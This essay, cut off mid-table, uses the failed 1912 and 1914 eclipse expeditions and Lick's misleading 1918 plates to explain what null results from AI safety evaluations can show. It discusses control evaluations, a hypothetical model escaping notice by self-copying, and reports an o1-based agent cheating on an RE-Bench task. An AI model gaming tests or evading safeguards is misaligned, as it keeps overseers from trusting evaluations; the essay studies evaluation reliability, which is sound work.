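# Failed eclipse tests and null results: what unreliable evaluations can and cannot show about AI safety claims

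## What does an eclipse expedition measure, and what does an AI safety evaluation test?

In 1911 Albert Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend a ray of starlight grazing it by 0.83 arcseconds, a very small angle. His figure was about half the true one. He asked astronomers to look for the effect during a total solar eclipse, when the Moon covers the Sun and the stars around it become visible. Expeditions went to Brazil in 1912 and to the Russian Empire in 1914 to measure it, but rain, cloud and war prevented any usable measurement. In 1915 Einstein completed the general theory of relativity and doubled his prediction, which had stood for four years without passing a test. Crispino and Paolantonio (2020), in *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun*, note that a successful measurement in either year would have counted against him.

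An AI safety evaluation looks for a dangerous ability or tendency in an AI system. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a model, and often the evaluators did not find the danger they were looking for. The value of that result depends on what the test could have found. The eclipse expeditions have no historical connection with AI and serve only as an illustration. They are useful here because physicists now know how much the Sun's gravity deflects light. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) reviews modern radio measurements that agree with Einstein's later value to within a few hundredths of a percent. We can therefore work out what a faulty observation would have led astronomers to believe, whereas evaluators of a new AI model have no known answer to compare their results with.

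### Two predictions, one twice the other

An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The Sun's disc is about 1,900 arcseconds across, so the two angles are roughly 1/2,000 and 1/1,000 of its width.

Einstein's 1911 argument began from the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody in a small closed room could tell gravity from steady acceleration. Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, set out the steps. Clocks deep in the Sun's gravity run slow compared with clocks far away. Once one allows for that, light near the Sun travels slightly slower than light farther out. A wave front passing the Sun lags at its inner end, and the whole front swings towards the Sun, much as a rowing boat turns when one oar drags. Adding up the turning along the whole path gives the deflection angle α, in radians:

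α = 2GM/(c²R)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light and R the distance from the Sun's centre at which the ray passes. For a ray that grazes the edge, R is the Sun's radius, about 696,000 km. Dividing 2GM/c², which is about 2.95 km, by R gives 4.2 millionths of a radian, or 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein's figure of 0.83 arcseconds differs only because he had less accurate values for the constants.

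The completed theory of 1915 gives α = 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds. The half that the 1911 value lacked comes from the curvature of space near the Sun, where a line that is straight at every point still bends relative to straight lines far away. Physicists now write the deflection at the Sun's edge as ½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds, where γ is the amount of space curvature a mass produces. General relativity sets γ to one. Setting γ to zero gives the 1911 value, which is also what Newton's theory gives for a particle moving at the speed of light.

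The historians Earman and Glymour call the 1911 derivation purely heuristic and foreign to the final theory, while the physicist Will regards it as correct as it stood. These views are compatible because the calculation was sound for the effect it covered but left out another effect of the same size, which more accurate constants could not have corrected.

The half deflection was too small by a factor of two, but it had the right order of magnitude, the right direction (stars near the Sun appear to shift away from it) and the right dependence on distance (both formulas halve when R doubles). A test therefore had to measure the size of the deflection. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, the report of the British expeditions of 1919, listed three possibilities to tell apart: no deflection, 0.87 arcseconds and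 1.75 arcseconds. An astronomer who tested only whether starlight bends would have found that it does, and might well have taken this as support for the incorrect value of 0.87 arcseconds.

### From a photographic plate to an angle

What the astronomer actually measures is a length. A telescope of focal length F turns a small angle on the sky into a distance on the photographic plate equal to F times the angle in radians. Charles Perrine, director of the Argentine National Observatory, took two cameras of 3⅓ m focal length to Brazil in 1912, on loan from the Lick Observatory in California, as Crispino (2020), in *The October 10, 1912 solar eclipse expeditions and the first attempt*, records. On a plate from such a camera one arcsecond covers about 0.016 mm. The full deflection at the Sun's edge is then

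3,333 mm × 1.75 / 206,265 ≈ 0.028 mm

where 206,265 is the number of arcseconds in a radian. The half deflection is about 0.014 mm. A human hair is several times thicker than either.

Even these figures make the measurement look easier than it is, because the glow of the Sun's outer atmosphere hides the stars closest to its edge. *Gravitational Starlight Deflection Measurements during the 21 August 2017 Total Solar Eclipse* (Bruns, 2018) gives a shift of 0.3 to 1 arcsecond for the measurable stars closest to the Sun in the sky, so a measurement good to 10 percent has to locate each star to within 0.03 to 0.1 arcseconds. On Perrine's plates, that would have been one or two thousandths of a millimetre, and less for the outer stars.

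The 1919 expeditions to Sobral in Brazil and the island of Principe off West Africa photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. In about five minutes of totality, the observers exposed as many glass plates as they could. They took 27 at Sobral, using two telescopes, and 16 on Principe. To measure whether the stars' apparent positions shifted when their light passed near the Sun, the astronomers also needed plates of the same stars at night, with the Sun in another part of the sky. The Sobral party returned to their telescopes in July to take theirs. On Principe the eclipse fell in the afternoon, so the same stars would not have been in the same position before dawn for many months. Arthur Eddington, who led that party, instead used plates taken at Oxford in January and February through the same lens.

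A measurer then laid one plate against another, film to film, and read off the small gap between the two images of each star with a micrometer. For a star at position (x, y) on the plate, Dyson and colleagues wrote the gaps in the two directions as

Dx = ax + by + c + αEx

Dy = dx + ey + f + αEy

The terms c and f allow for plates whose centres do not coincide, b and d mainly for a slight rotation of one plate against the other, and a and e for a difference of scale. The term α is the deflection at a standard distance from the Sun, and Ex and Ey describe how it falls off with distance and which way it points for each star. Seven stars give seven equations in each direction, with four unknowns, and the method of least squares finds the values that fit best. Atmospheric refraction and the Earth's motion also shift the stars' apparent positions, but these effects could be calculated beforehand.

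A change in scale can look like gravitational deflection. If the telescope's focal length grows between one set of plates and the other, because the tube warms or a lens moves, every star image shifts outwards from the centre of the plate, which is near the Sun. Kennefick (2007) explains in *Not Only Because of Theory* that astronomers can separate the two effects because deflection is greatest for the stars nearest the Sun, while a scale shift is greatest for those farthest away. The numbers below are for a focal length too long by one part in 10,000, which would be a third of a millimetre for Perrine's cameras.

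| Distance from the Sun's centre | Full deflection | Half deflection | False shift from the scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.92″ | 0.46″ | 0.18″ |
| 1° | 0.46″ | 0.23″ | 0.36″ |
| 1.5° | 0.31″ | 0.15″ | 0.54″ |

Astronomers can distinguish the two patterns if they have many stars at different distances, but may not be able to with only a handful. Cloud left Eddington with two useful plates showing five stars each, and Dyson and colleagues calculated that a scale error of one part in 10,000 would have moved the Principe result by 0.68 arcseconds, most of the gap between the half deflection and the full one. By the arithmetic of the 1920 report, a change in focal length of tenths of a millimetre was plainly enough to distort the result. Earman and Glymour warn that a hundredth of a millimetre can matter, but that looks too strict, since it would shift the result by only about 0.02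 arcseconds.

Check plates helped show whether the instrument itself was shifting the star images. They were photographed through the same instrument as the eclipse plates but showed a different patch of sky, without the Sun. At Principe, Eddington photographed a field around the bright star Arcturus, at the same height above the horizon as the eclipse field, and compared it with plates of the same field taken at Oxford. If the voyage had damaged the lens, or the mirror that fed light into the telescope was distorting the images, the stars in the Arcturus field would have shifted too. They did not shift in any way that resembled the eclipse result. One of them lay close to where the largest deflection was expected on the eclipse plates, and its average error in the relevant direction was 0.13 arcseconds, compared with shifts of about 1 arcsecond for the stars near the Sun. Eddington also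 used the check plates to calculate the difference in scale between the Oxford and Principe photographs, which he could not have determined from the five stars on the eclipse plates alone.

Using a check plate assumes that the telescope was in the same state on both occasions. Earman and Glymour point out that this assumption easily fails, because eclipse plates are taken by day and check plates at night, when the temperature differs. At Principe the temperature happened to vary little. At Sobral, one of the two telescopes was in good focus two nights before the eclipse, produced blurred stars during it, and was in focus again in July, although nobody had changed the adjustment. A check plate taken at night would not have revealed the problem. The observers attributed it to the Sun heating the mirror, but they could not tell whether the scale had changed or the images had only blurred.

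A century later, Bruns avoided most of this by photographing calibration fields on both sides of the Sun during totality and taking the undisturbed star positions from a catalogue. His result was 1.752 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3 percent.

### What an AI safety evaluation tests

AI evaluations have no equivalent of the eclipse expedition's photographic plates and formula, and often no agreed unit of measurement. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field, Grey and Segerie (2025) say an evaluation needs three things: a specific property or risk to assess, a method of gathering evidence about it, and a way of drawing conclusions from that evidence. They distinguish evaluations from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. An evaluation may include benchmarks, but it starts from a way things could go wrong. For example, if the worry is that a model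 could exploit security flaws to gain computing power, copy itself onto other machines and escape notice, the evaluator works out what the model would have to be able to do, then builds tasks to test those abilities.

The property may be an ability or a tendency. A test of ability measures what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance, and a test of tendency measures what it does when it has several options and nobody is pushing it. A model might be able to write malicious software but decline to do so in almost every conversation, so a tester could infer little about its skill from how often it refuses, or the reverse. In practice, ability and tendency are hard to separate. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires a model to know the facts and report them honestly. If a newer model gives more true answers, it may have become more honest, or it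 may just know more.

Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if the model worked against them. A clean result may mean that the safeguards caught the model's attempts, or that the model lacked the skill to make a serious one. Safety that depends on the model's lack of skill may not carry over to the next model.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. They may write better instructions, sample many answers and keep the best one, train the model further on similar tasks, or give it scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task in steps. Elicitation matters because a score alone is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves four problems out of ten might have solved seven with better tools. Grey and Segerie describe evaluations of dangerous abilities as giving upper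 bounds on risk. That seems generous, since they acknowledge in the same review that a test can show an ability is present but cannot conclusively prove it absent. An upper bound is better understood as the aim of these evaluations, and how close an evaluator gets to it depends on the elicitation.

Inferring a safety claim from a test score takes several steps, which are easy to run together. Suppose a model completes none of 50 hacking tasks. To conclude that it cannot carry out such attacks, we must assume that the tasks were a fair sample and that the elicitation was good. To conclude that releasing it carries an acceptably low risk, we must also assume that users will not get more out of it than the evaluators did, and that this ability will not combine with others into something nobody tested. Companies have built such inferences into their rules, under which a null result allows development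 to continue. According to the review, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the containment levels in biology laboratories, and requires tests in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous replication before development goes further.

### Failed tests, biased measurements and informative null results

Evaluators can report "We found no evidence of a dangerous ability" after very different events. The eclipse expeditions include an example of each kind.

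A failed test produces no usable data. In 1912, rain kept Perrine from photographing the eclipsed Sun, so he had nothing to measure. This would have happened whether the deflection was zero, 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds, so it gave no reason to prefer any of those values. Failed tests of AI systems can be harder to recognise because they usually still produce output. Grey and Segerie mention a run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the testing organisation METR, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the problem. The run failed as a test of ability because it could not, on its own, show whether the agent had the ability being tested, although it did give some evidence of a tendency to cheat.

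A biased measurement produces data that look usable but that a fault has shifted in one direction, and collecting more of the same data does not correct the shift. Random error does shrink with more data. Turbulence in the air makes star images jump about, and in the 2017 observations Bruns found that it displaced them by about 0.4 arcseconds in a single short exposure, as much as the deflection of many of the stars. Because the jumps go in all directions, random errors of that size should average down to about 0.06 arcseconds over the 45 images he collected. An error in the scale affects all 45 images alike, so averaging does not reduce it. Weak elicitation is also a bias. If evaluators give a model a poor set of tools, its scores will be too low on every run, and a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of what it can do with those tools.

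A null result is informative when the test would probably have detected the effect if it existed. Eddington's check plates are a good example. He was looking for an instrument fault large enough to explain shifts of about 1 arcsecond. The probable error of a single position on those plates was about 0.22 arcseconds, so a fault of that size should have been detectable, and he found none. However, the plates could not have ruled out a fault of a tenth of an arcsecond, or one that appeared only in daylight.

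A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds the thing when it is there. It was zero for the eclipse expeditions rained out in 1912, and for most evaluations of AI models it lies between zero and one. How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on the test's sensitivity and its false alarm rate. Eddington could estimate how small a shift his check plates would detect from the scatter in the star positions, but the scatter in a model's scores doesn't show how sensitive an evaluation is, because it doesn't include abilities that the elicitation missed. An evaluator needs other evidence, such as a positive control, in which a model known to have the dangerous ability takes the same test to see whether the test detects it.

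## Why did the expeditions of 1912 and 1914 leave Einstein's prediction untested?

Astronomers looked for the bending of starlight on old eclipse photographs in 1912, during an eclipse in Brazil that October, and during another in the Russian Empire in August 1914. None of the three attempts succeeded. By the time anyone had photographed an eclipse well enough to measure the deflection, Einstein had doubled his prediction for reasons unrelated to these attempts.

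### Old plates taken for another purpose

Einstein was teaching in Prague when he published the half deflection in 1911, and astronomers took almost no notice. A colleague there, Leo Pollak, wrote to other observatories for him. The only astronomer who took up the question was Erwin Freundlich, a 26-year-old assistant at the Royal Observatory in Berlin. Hentschel, in *Erwin Finlay Freundlich and Testing Einstein's Theory of Relativity*, describes him as a trained mathematician who was tired of cataloguing stars and glad of the distraction. Einstein wrote to him on 1 September 1911 that if starlight did not bend at all, "the assumptions of the theory are not correct", and admitted that the assumptions were daring (quoted in Hentschel 1992, *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*).

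Eclipses are rare and expeditions are expensive, so Freundlich first looked for existing photographs. In October 1911 he met Charles Perrine in Berlin. Before moving to Argentina, Perrine had photographed several eclipses for the Lick Observatory while searching for Vulcan, a planet that some astronomers thought might orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury. Perrine doubted that his plates would help, but Freundlich wrote to William Wallace Campbell, the director of Lick, whose first reply was lost in the post. In June 1912 Campbell sent copies of plates from Sumatra (1901), Spain (1905) and Flint Island in the Pacific (1908). The Flint Island plates alone showed several hundred star images.

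There were plenty of stars, but Hentschel lists four faults that made them useless for testing Einstein's prediction. On most of the plates the Sun stood near the edge, where the lens distorted the images most. The exposures were suited to the bright corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, and lasted four to six seconds, but faint stars needed 40 to 60. The clockwork that turned the camera followed the Sun instead of the stars. Since the Sun drifts against the stars by about 0.04 arcseconds every second, a one-minute exposure would have smeared each star into a streak about 2.5 arcseconds long, more than the full deflection at the Sun's edge. Nobody could tell whether a plate had contracted during the exposure, for instance when the air suddenly cooled.

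None of this had mattered much to Perrine when he searched for the hypothetical planet Vulcan. He only had to notice a point of light that was missing from the star maps, and the plates were good enough for that even if the point was slightly blurred. They were hopeless for measuring a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Freundlich first measured a plate from the Smithsonian Institution, using a measuring machine that the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild lent him. He took the positions of the stars near the Sun on several days, but his readings of the same blurred images disagreed so badly that he gave up on the plate. The Lick plates were better but still not sharp enough. In 1913 he published this outcome in the journal *Astronomische Nachrichten* and put the question off "until really usable material is available". Campbell wrote to him that this was about what Lick had expected.

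Freundlich reported his failure carefully. By repeating his measurements, he had learned that the plates could not have shown him the bending of light even if it was there, and he reported this. He could have written only that he had searched the plates of several eclipses and found no bending. That would have been true, and many readers would have counted it against Einstein.

Einstein and Freundlich also discussed photographing stars near the Sun in daylight instead of during an eclipse. In October 1913 Einstein wrote to the American solar astronomer George Ellery Hale, looking for an alternative to eclipses. The daylight method was unworkable because the air scatters too much sunlight.

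### Rain at Cristina, October 1912

The next total eclipse crossed Brazil on 10 October 1912. Freundlich asked Perrine to photograph the stars around the Sun, and Campbell offered to lend the lenses that Lick had used in the search for Vulcan. Perrine could avoid the faults of the old plates because he knew beforehand what he wanted to measure.

Perrine arrived in Rio de Janeiro on 18 September with three assistants and almost two tons of equipment. According to Crispino, British, French, Chilean, Brazilian and a second Argentine party also came, but only Perrine's team meant to measure the bending of light. The others mainly planned to study the corona, or the eclipse's effects on magnetism and electricity in the air. Arthur Eddington was there with a party from Greenwich, and the two teams dined together in Rio. Crispino and Paolantonio wonder whether Eddington first heard of Einstein's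 prediction from Perrine that evening, but no record shows whether Perrine mentioned it.

Perrine set up his cameras at Cristina, in the hills of Minas Gerais, but bad weather kept the astronomers from observing the eclipse. The sky clouded over two days beforehand. According to Crispino, it rained without stopping from the day before the eclipse until the day after, while Perrine remembered intermittent rain over more than four days.

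Having more teams would not have helped, because the same weather covered them all. The British, French and main Brazilian parties were at Passa Quatro, about 50 miles away, and kept their telescopes under canvas. No station in Brazil saw the eclipsed Sun, so even if every team had been trying to measure the deflection, all of them would have failed.

The expeditions still had results to report from that day, but none of them bore on whether light bends. Perrine's team measured how much light came through the cloud and timed the beginning and end of totality. At Passa Quatro, observers recorded the Earth's magnetism and the electrical state of the air, since neither measurement needs a clear sky. The head of the Chilean party gave a public talk in Rio about his results.

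### War and cloud, August 1914

For the eclipse of 21 August 1914, Freundlich planned his own expedition to the Crimea. The director of his observatory, Hermann Struve, refused to pay for it. Einstein promised to find private money if official funds were not available, and the chemist Emil Fischer and the Krupp company, a steel and arms manufacturer, eventually provided it. Freundlich put together four cameras, partly from telescope parts that Perrine lent him, and arranged to join the Argentine team at Feodosia on the Black Sea coast.

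Freundlich left Berlin on 19 July, three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Weinstein (2012), in *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I*, writes that he reached Feodosia on 25 July, but Earman and Glymour write that he never got there. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Three days later the Russian authorities interned Freundlich in Odessa and impounded his instruments, including a telescope worth 20,000 marks. Einstein wrote to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest that he was worried about his "good astronomer", who would now be a prisoner instead of observing the eclipse. The Russians released Freundlich in a prisoner exchange on 29 August, eight days after the eclipse.

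The war did not stop the other two teams that hoped to measure the deflection. The Russian government gave both the Argentine and the Lick astronomers permission to observe, according to the University of St Andrews' *How the Start of World War 1 Disrupted the 1914 Total Solar Eclipse Expeditions*. At Feodosia, Perrine's team had lent some of its equipment to Freundlich and received the rest late, so it could not take over his programme. It took photographs through the cloud but could not measure any star positions on them. Campbell and his colleague Heber Curtis had their own cameras at Brovary, near Kyiv, but saw only cloud, and had to leave their instruments in Russia when they went home. By the spring of 1918 the instruments had only reached Japan, so the Lick astronomers had to photograph that year's eclipse with borrowed lenses.

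The sky was clear elsewhere along the track, but the cameras suited to the test were in another part of Europe. At Härnösand in Sweden, a British party photographed the corona in perfect weather. In *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses*, Rüdiger (2026) notes that a well-equipped German party under Adolf Miethe, a professor of photography in Berlin, had equally good conditions in northern Norway, and asks what might have happened if Freundlich had gone with Miethe. Freundlich would have had to bring suitable cameras, since pictures taken for the corona had already failed him once.

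The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* of Einstein's collected papers gives two causes for the failure in 1914, internment for Freundlich and cloud for the expeditions from neutral and allied countries. Popular accounts usually blame the war. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, for instance, writes in *What Einstein Got Wrong* (Scientific American, 2015) that the outbreak of war pre-empted the observation. Without the war, though, Freundlich would have been beside the Argentine team at Feodosia, under the same cloud. He might have caught a gap that they missed, especially with four more cameras and his borrowed parts in use, but more probably he would have come home with four sets of unusable plates.

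### How Einstein came to double the figure

Einstein had no measurement to go on, but he grew much more confident in his theory between 1911 and 1914 for theoretical reasons.

In 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich and began to work with Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former fellow student. In 1913 they published an outline of a new theory of gravity, which historians call the *Entwurf* theory after the German word for outline. It already described gravity by the geometry of space and time, as general relativity does, but its field equations, which determine this geometry from the matter present, were different. Weinstein explains that Einstein assumed space itself was flat in order to recover Newton's results for weak gravity. In the notation of the previous section, γ was still zero, so the new theory gave the same half deflection as the old one.

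At this stage Einstein wanted to use eclipse observations to decide between competing theories. In August 1913 he told Freundlich that the serious rival to his own was a theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which was consistent, did without the equivalence principle and predicted no bending of light. Astronomers would have to settle the matter, he wrote, because "nothing can be done here through theoretical means" (in Hentschel's translation).

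Seven months later, in March 1914, Einstein (1914) wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he had calculated that his equations kept their form in many kinds of accelerated motion, including rotation. He was now "completely satisfied" and no longer doubted the system, whether or not the astronomers managed to observe the coming eclipse, because its logic seemed so evident to him.

Einstein wrote that he did not need the observation to succeed, which is weaker than saying he would ignore it if it went against him. The editors at the Einstein Papers Project think his air of certainty may at times have been a pose, though many who met him took it as genuine. They also insist that he was never indifferent to experiment. He had just offered to raise the money for Freundlich's expedition.

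Still, both the system he had stopped doubting and the calculation that had reassured him were wrong. *Nova Geminorum 1912 and the Origin of the Idea of Gravitational Lensing* (Sauer, 2007) describes how he came to abandon the system in the autumn of 1915. He had known for some time about a problem with Mercury's orbit, which turns slowly around the Sun. Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained, and the *Entwurf* theory accounted for only 17. Then, at the end of September, Einstein discovered that his equations failed for a rotating frame of reference, one of the cases he had singled out to Besso as a success. By 12 October he had also found a gap in his derivation of the equations.

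Einstein replaced the *Entwurf* equations in four papers in November 1915. The new equations gave the right motion for Mercury, and he remarked in the paper on Mercury that they also doubled the predicted deflection of light. The doubling came from the curvature of space, which the *Entwurf* theory had left out. Sauer thinks it unlikely that Einstein had considered any value other than the old one even in early October. The correction was a by-product of changes he was making to the theory for other reasons. The first printing of his 1916 review article then gave the formula wrong, again by a factor of two.

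Einstein corrected the figure without eclipse data, but he did rely on other observations. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit for decades, and its mismatch with the old equations was one of his three reasons for giving them up. He dropped the half deflection, which had never failed a test of its own, because the theory that produced it was failing elsewhere. In December 1915 he called the bending of light the new theory's most characteristic consequence and complained that "precisely this consequence has not been subjected to any test". He was writing about the new value, but the old one had also gone untested for the previous four years.

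### Would a successful measurement have proved him wrong?

Crispino and Paolantonio write that successful observations in 1912 or 1914 "would have proven Einstein wrong". In Scientific American, Krauss calls the half deflection a near-disastrous mathematical error and says that Einstein "was lucky that the observation never happened". *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) describes the storm over Brazil as fortunate for him, with the word in quotation marks. All of these remarks rest on two assumptions that are not obviously true: that a measurement would have been precise enough to tell the two values apart, and that people at the time would have taken the difference as a refutation.

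Precision can be worked out. Suppose that the weather had been good and that the astronomers had measured exactly 1.75 arcseconds, the true value. Suppose too that their errors followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable this result is if the full deflection is true than if the half deflection is true:

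likelihood ratio = exp[(1.75 − 0.87)² / 2σ²]

The same method compares the half deflection with no deflection, the choice Einstein put to Freundlich in 1913. The last column of the table does not assume a perfect result. It gives the probability that random error alone would have pushed the measured value below 1.31 arcseconds, closer to the half deflection than to the full one.

| Standard deviation | Full against half deflection | Half against no deflection | Chance of a result nearer the half deflection |
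|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178″ | about 200,000 to 1 | over a million billion to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.444″ | about 7 to 1 | about 330 to 1 | 16% |
| 2″ | about 1.1 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 | 41% |
| Rained out | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | no result |

With an error of 0.178 arcseconds, the measured value would have been strong evidence against the half deflection. With an error of 0.444 arcseconds, the same value would have been only weak evidence, and about one time in six the result would have landed nearer to the wrong prediction. With an error of 2 arcseconds, the astronomers would have had plates, star positions and a number to publish, but they would have learned little more than if rain had prevented the observations.

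The two smaller errors come from the British measurements of 1919, and the earlier expeditions might have been less accurate. Will points out that Britain's Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, recommended the 1919 eclipse because an unusual number of bright stars would surround the Sun. Perrine and Freundlich would also have been the first people to attempt the measurement. The calculation assumes that the errors were purely random, but a small change of focal length could have shifted the whole result. Freundlich's later work gives some idea of this risk. When he finally photographed an eclipse under a clear sky, in Sumatra in 1929, he obtained 2.2 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, exceeding the true value by about as much as the larger of the 1919 errors.

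Another problem with the figure of 200,000 to 1 is that nobody in 1914 could have calculated it, because it compares the half deflection with the full deflection, which no one had yet proposed. An astronomer who measured 1.75 arcseconds could have compared it only with Einstein's 0.87 and Nordström's zero, and would have suspected a fault in the telescope. If the error was 0.178, the result would be almost five standard deviations above Einstein's value, a clear mismatch even without a rival theory. If the error was 0.444, it would be two standard deviations above, and chance alone produces a miss that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. The obvious reading would then have been that light bends, that Nordström was wrong, and that the measured value was rather high.

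Einstein would probably have read it in the same way. Hentschel concludes from Einstein's letters and publications that he cared mostly about whether the effects he predicted existed, because he thought the instruments of the time could not measure them precisely. A middling observation in August 1914 could therefore have strengthened the *Entwurf* theory shortly before its equations failed. The conclusion that light bends would have been correct, but it would have made a value half the correct size seem more credible. Krauss is right that the theory's first prediction would have disagreed with the data, but he does not consider the size of the error, which would have determined whether anybody noticed.

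The historical evidence is mixed on how Einstein would have responded to a good measurement that everyone trusted. He disliked patching his theories. In *The Times* in November 1919 he wrote of general relativity that if any deduction from it proved untenable, "it must be given up", because he saw no way to modify it without destroying the whole. Hentschel finds the same attitude from 1907 to 1927. By that standard, a secure result of 1.75 arcseconds in 1914 should have led him to abandon the *Entwurf* theory.

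On the other hand, Einstein did not readily accept contrary results. In the 1920s the American physicist Dayton Miller reported signs that the speed of light depended on its direction, which would have contradicted a basic premise of relativity. Einstein said publicly that the theory could not survive if Miller was right. He also said there was practically no chance of this, because the results were irregular and conflicted with another experiment, and he suspected that temperature had affected the apparatus. He also took little notice of Freundlich's 2.2 arcseconds from Sumatra, and left general relativity as it was. Both cases date from after 1919, when he had much more evidence on his side, so they are an imperfect guide to what he would have done in 1914. But he had just told Besso then that the logic was too evident to doubt, and he would have had little trouble finding fault with a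 single set of eclipse plates.

A result of zero would have undermined the equivalence principle, the foundation of Einstein's work on gravity since 1907, and he had told Freundlich in 1911 that he would accept the consequence. A result of 1.75 arcseconds, twice what he expected, would have left the principle standing, since it accounts for half of the deflection, and shown that something else bends light by the same amount. That would have contradicted his assumption that space near the Sun is flat, which he gave up anyway 15 months after the eclipse in Russia. Neither Hentschel nor the editors of the collected papers claim that he would have carried on regardless, but the evidence they document makes it likely that a good measurement would have made him abandon one version of his theory and not the whole project. "Proven Einstein wrong" is fair if it means the *Entwurf* theory, which was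 wrong, as he would have found out a year earlier.

There is a better case that the failed expeditions were lucky for Einstein's reputation. The blog aetherczar, in *5.2.6 The Great Eclipse of 1919*, quotes one of his biographers, who imagines that Freundlich had measured 1.7 arcseconds in 1914. Einstein's calculation of the same figure a year later would then have seemed tame, and people would have taken it for an arbitrary adjustment to fit the measurement. Physicists who followed the mathematics could have seen that it wasn't arbitrary, because the new equations determine the deflection and Einstein had arrived at them through other problems. But few people in 1919 could follow the mathematics, and for everyone else it mattered a great deal that he had predicted the number before anyone measured it.

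The failures may well have been a loss for physics. A reliable measurement of twice the expected deflection would have been a strong hint that space near the Sun is curved, and Einstein could have had it while he was still working with the wrong equations. Krauss admits that no one knows how this would have affected the history of science, and the University of St Andrews' *First Attempt to Verify Einstein's Theory on Gravitation Through Eclipse Observations* likewise leaves open what would have resulted from a successful test in 1912.

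In November 1915 Einstein complained to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that "only the intrigues of miserable people" were holding up the test, and signed himself "Your infuriated Einstein". According to Hentschel, he added in the same letter that the delay was not so painful after all, because the theory seemed secure enough to him, especially since the spectrum of sunlight appeared to show the shift towards red that he had also predicted. By the beginning of 1919, according to the Einstein Papers Project, nearly all the astronomers who studied that spectrum thought their measurements contradicted this prediction.

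## When do bad measurements mislead more than no measurements?

Like the sunlight measurements, a set of eclipse photographs counted against Einstein in 1919. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory had taken them the summer before, and in July 1919 their director, Campbell, announced that they ruled out the full deflection. He was wrong, and he took nearly a year and a half to conclude that the plates could not support an answer either way. The plates misled astronomers more than the rained-out eclipse in Brazil, which had produced no measurements, because they gave astronomers a reason to believe the wrong number.

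### Goldendale, June 1918

The Lick team watched the eclipse of 8 June 1918 from Goldendale in Washington State while its own cameras were still on their way home from Russia. Earman and Glymour, working from letters, write that Campbell gave up waiting for the cameras about five weeks before the eclipse and borrowed two lenses from an observatory in Oakland. The team built the mountings at the site in the last two weeks, with wooden tubes and a driving clock that Campbell later called inferior.

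The lenses were not designed for measuring star positions. In sharp focus they covered only a small patch of sky, so Heber Curtis, who ran the cameras, set the plates between the best focus for the centre and the best focus for the edge. This captured more stars but blurred them. He exposed one plate with each lens through a hole in the clouds, and the plates showed 50 stars.

Curtis then returned to war work and did not get back to the plates until about May 1919. He apparently did not trust the images enough to fit the usual equations, so he used a cruder method, dividing the stars into an inner and an outer group and comparing how far each had moved on average. The inner group, being nearer the Sun, should have moved farther, by 0.08 arcseconds under the half deflection and 0.15 under the full one. Curtis found a difference of 0.05.

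Campbell was in England that summer and reported this to the Royal Astronomical Society on 11 July 1919. In his opinion the results "preclude the larger Einstein effect, but not the smaller amount". The British party at Sobral began photographing its comparison plates the same day, according to Dyson and colleagues.

Campbell claimed much more than the measurement could support. The two predictions differed by 0.07 arcseconds, and 0.05 is almost as close to zero as it is to 0.08, so one could hardly have distinguished the half deflection from no deflection using these plates. It is also unclear from his talk whether or how Curtis had determined the scale of the plates. If the average distances of the two groups from the Sun differed by half a degree, a scale error of one part in 18,000 would have turned a true difference of 0.15 into the 0.05 that Curtis measured. Dyson and colleagues wrote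 in 1920 that, judging by what Lick had made public, the random error alone was too large for anyone to choose between the three possibilities.

Freundlich heard of Campbell's preliminary view anyway, and in September 1919 he wrote to Einstein that the Americans had not been able to demonstrate the bending of light. Nearly a century later, Will summarises the Lick work as having "found no deflection", although Curtis's figure was not zero and Campbell had explicitly not ruled out the smaller effect.

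### Two years with the same plates

Curtis kept measuring for another year, then left Lick in July 1920 to direct the Allegheny Observatory in Pittsburgh. That month Campbell wrote to him that new computations by an assistant, Adelaide Hobe, also seemed to disagree with Einstein. Eleven days later he wrote again to advise Curtis to say little or nothing about the results, because someone had miscopied figures from the notebooks to the computation sheets.

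In September Campbell decided to measure everything again and found that the comparison plates, taken at Lick in January 1919, were no good either. He mounted the borrowed lenses on the side of the observatory's large reflecting telescope and took new plates, but they were overexposed and the stars were elongated. On 20 December 1920 he told Curtis that the lenses "cannot be depended upon to answer the Einstein question either positively or negatively". He proposed to publish a short note about the bad luck with the equipment.

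Curtis wanted to publish the numbers as well. He drafted a statement with twelve values for the deflection at the Sun's edge, four from Goldendale and eight from plates that Lick astronomers had taken in Georgia in 1900 for other purposes. For each Goldendale plate he had measured the east–west and the north–south shifts separately:

| Goldendale plate | East–west | North–south |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.55″ | 0.53″ |
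| B | 1.76″ | 0.22″ |

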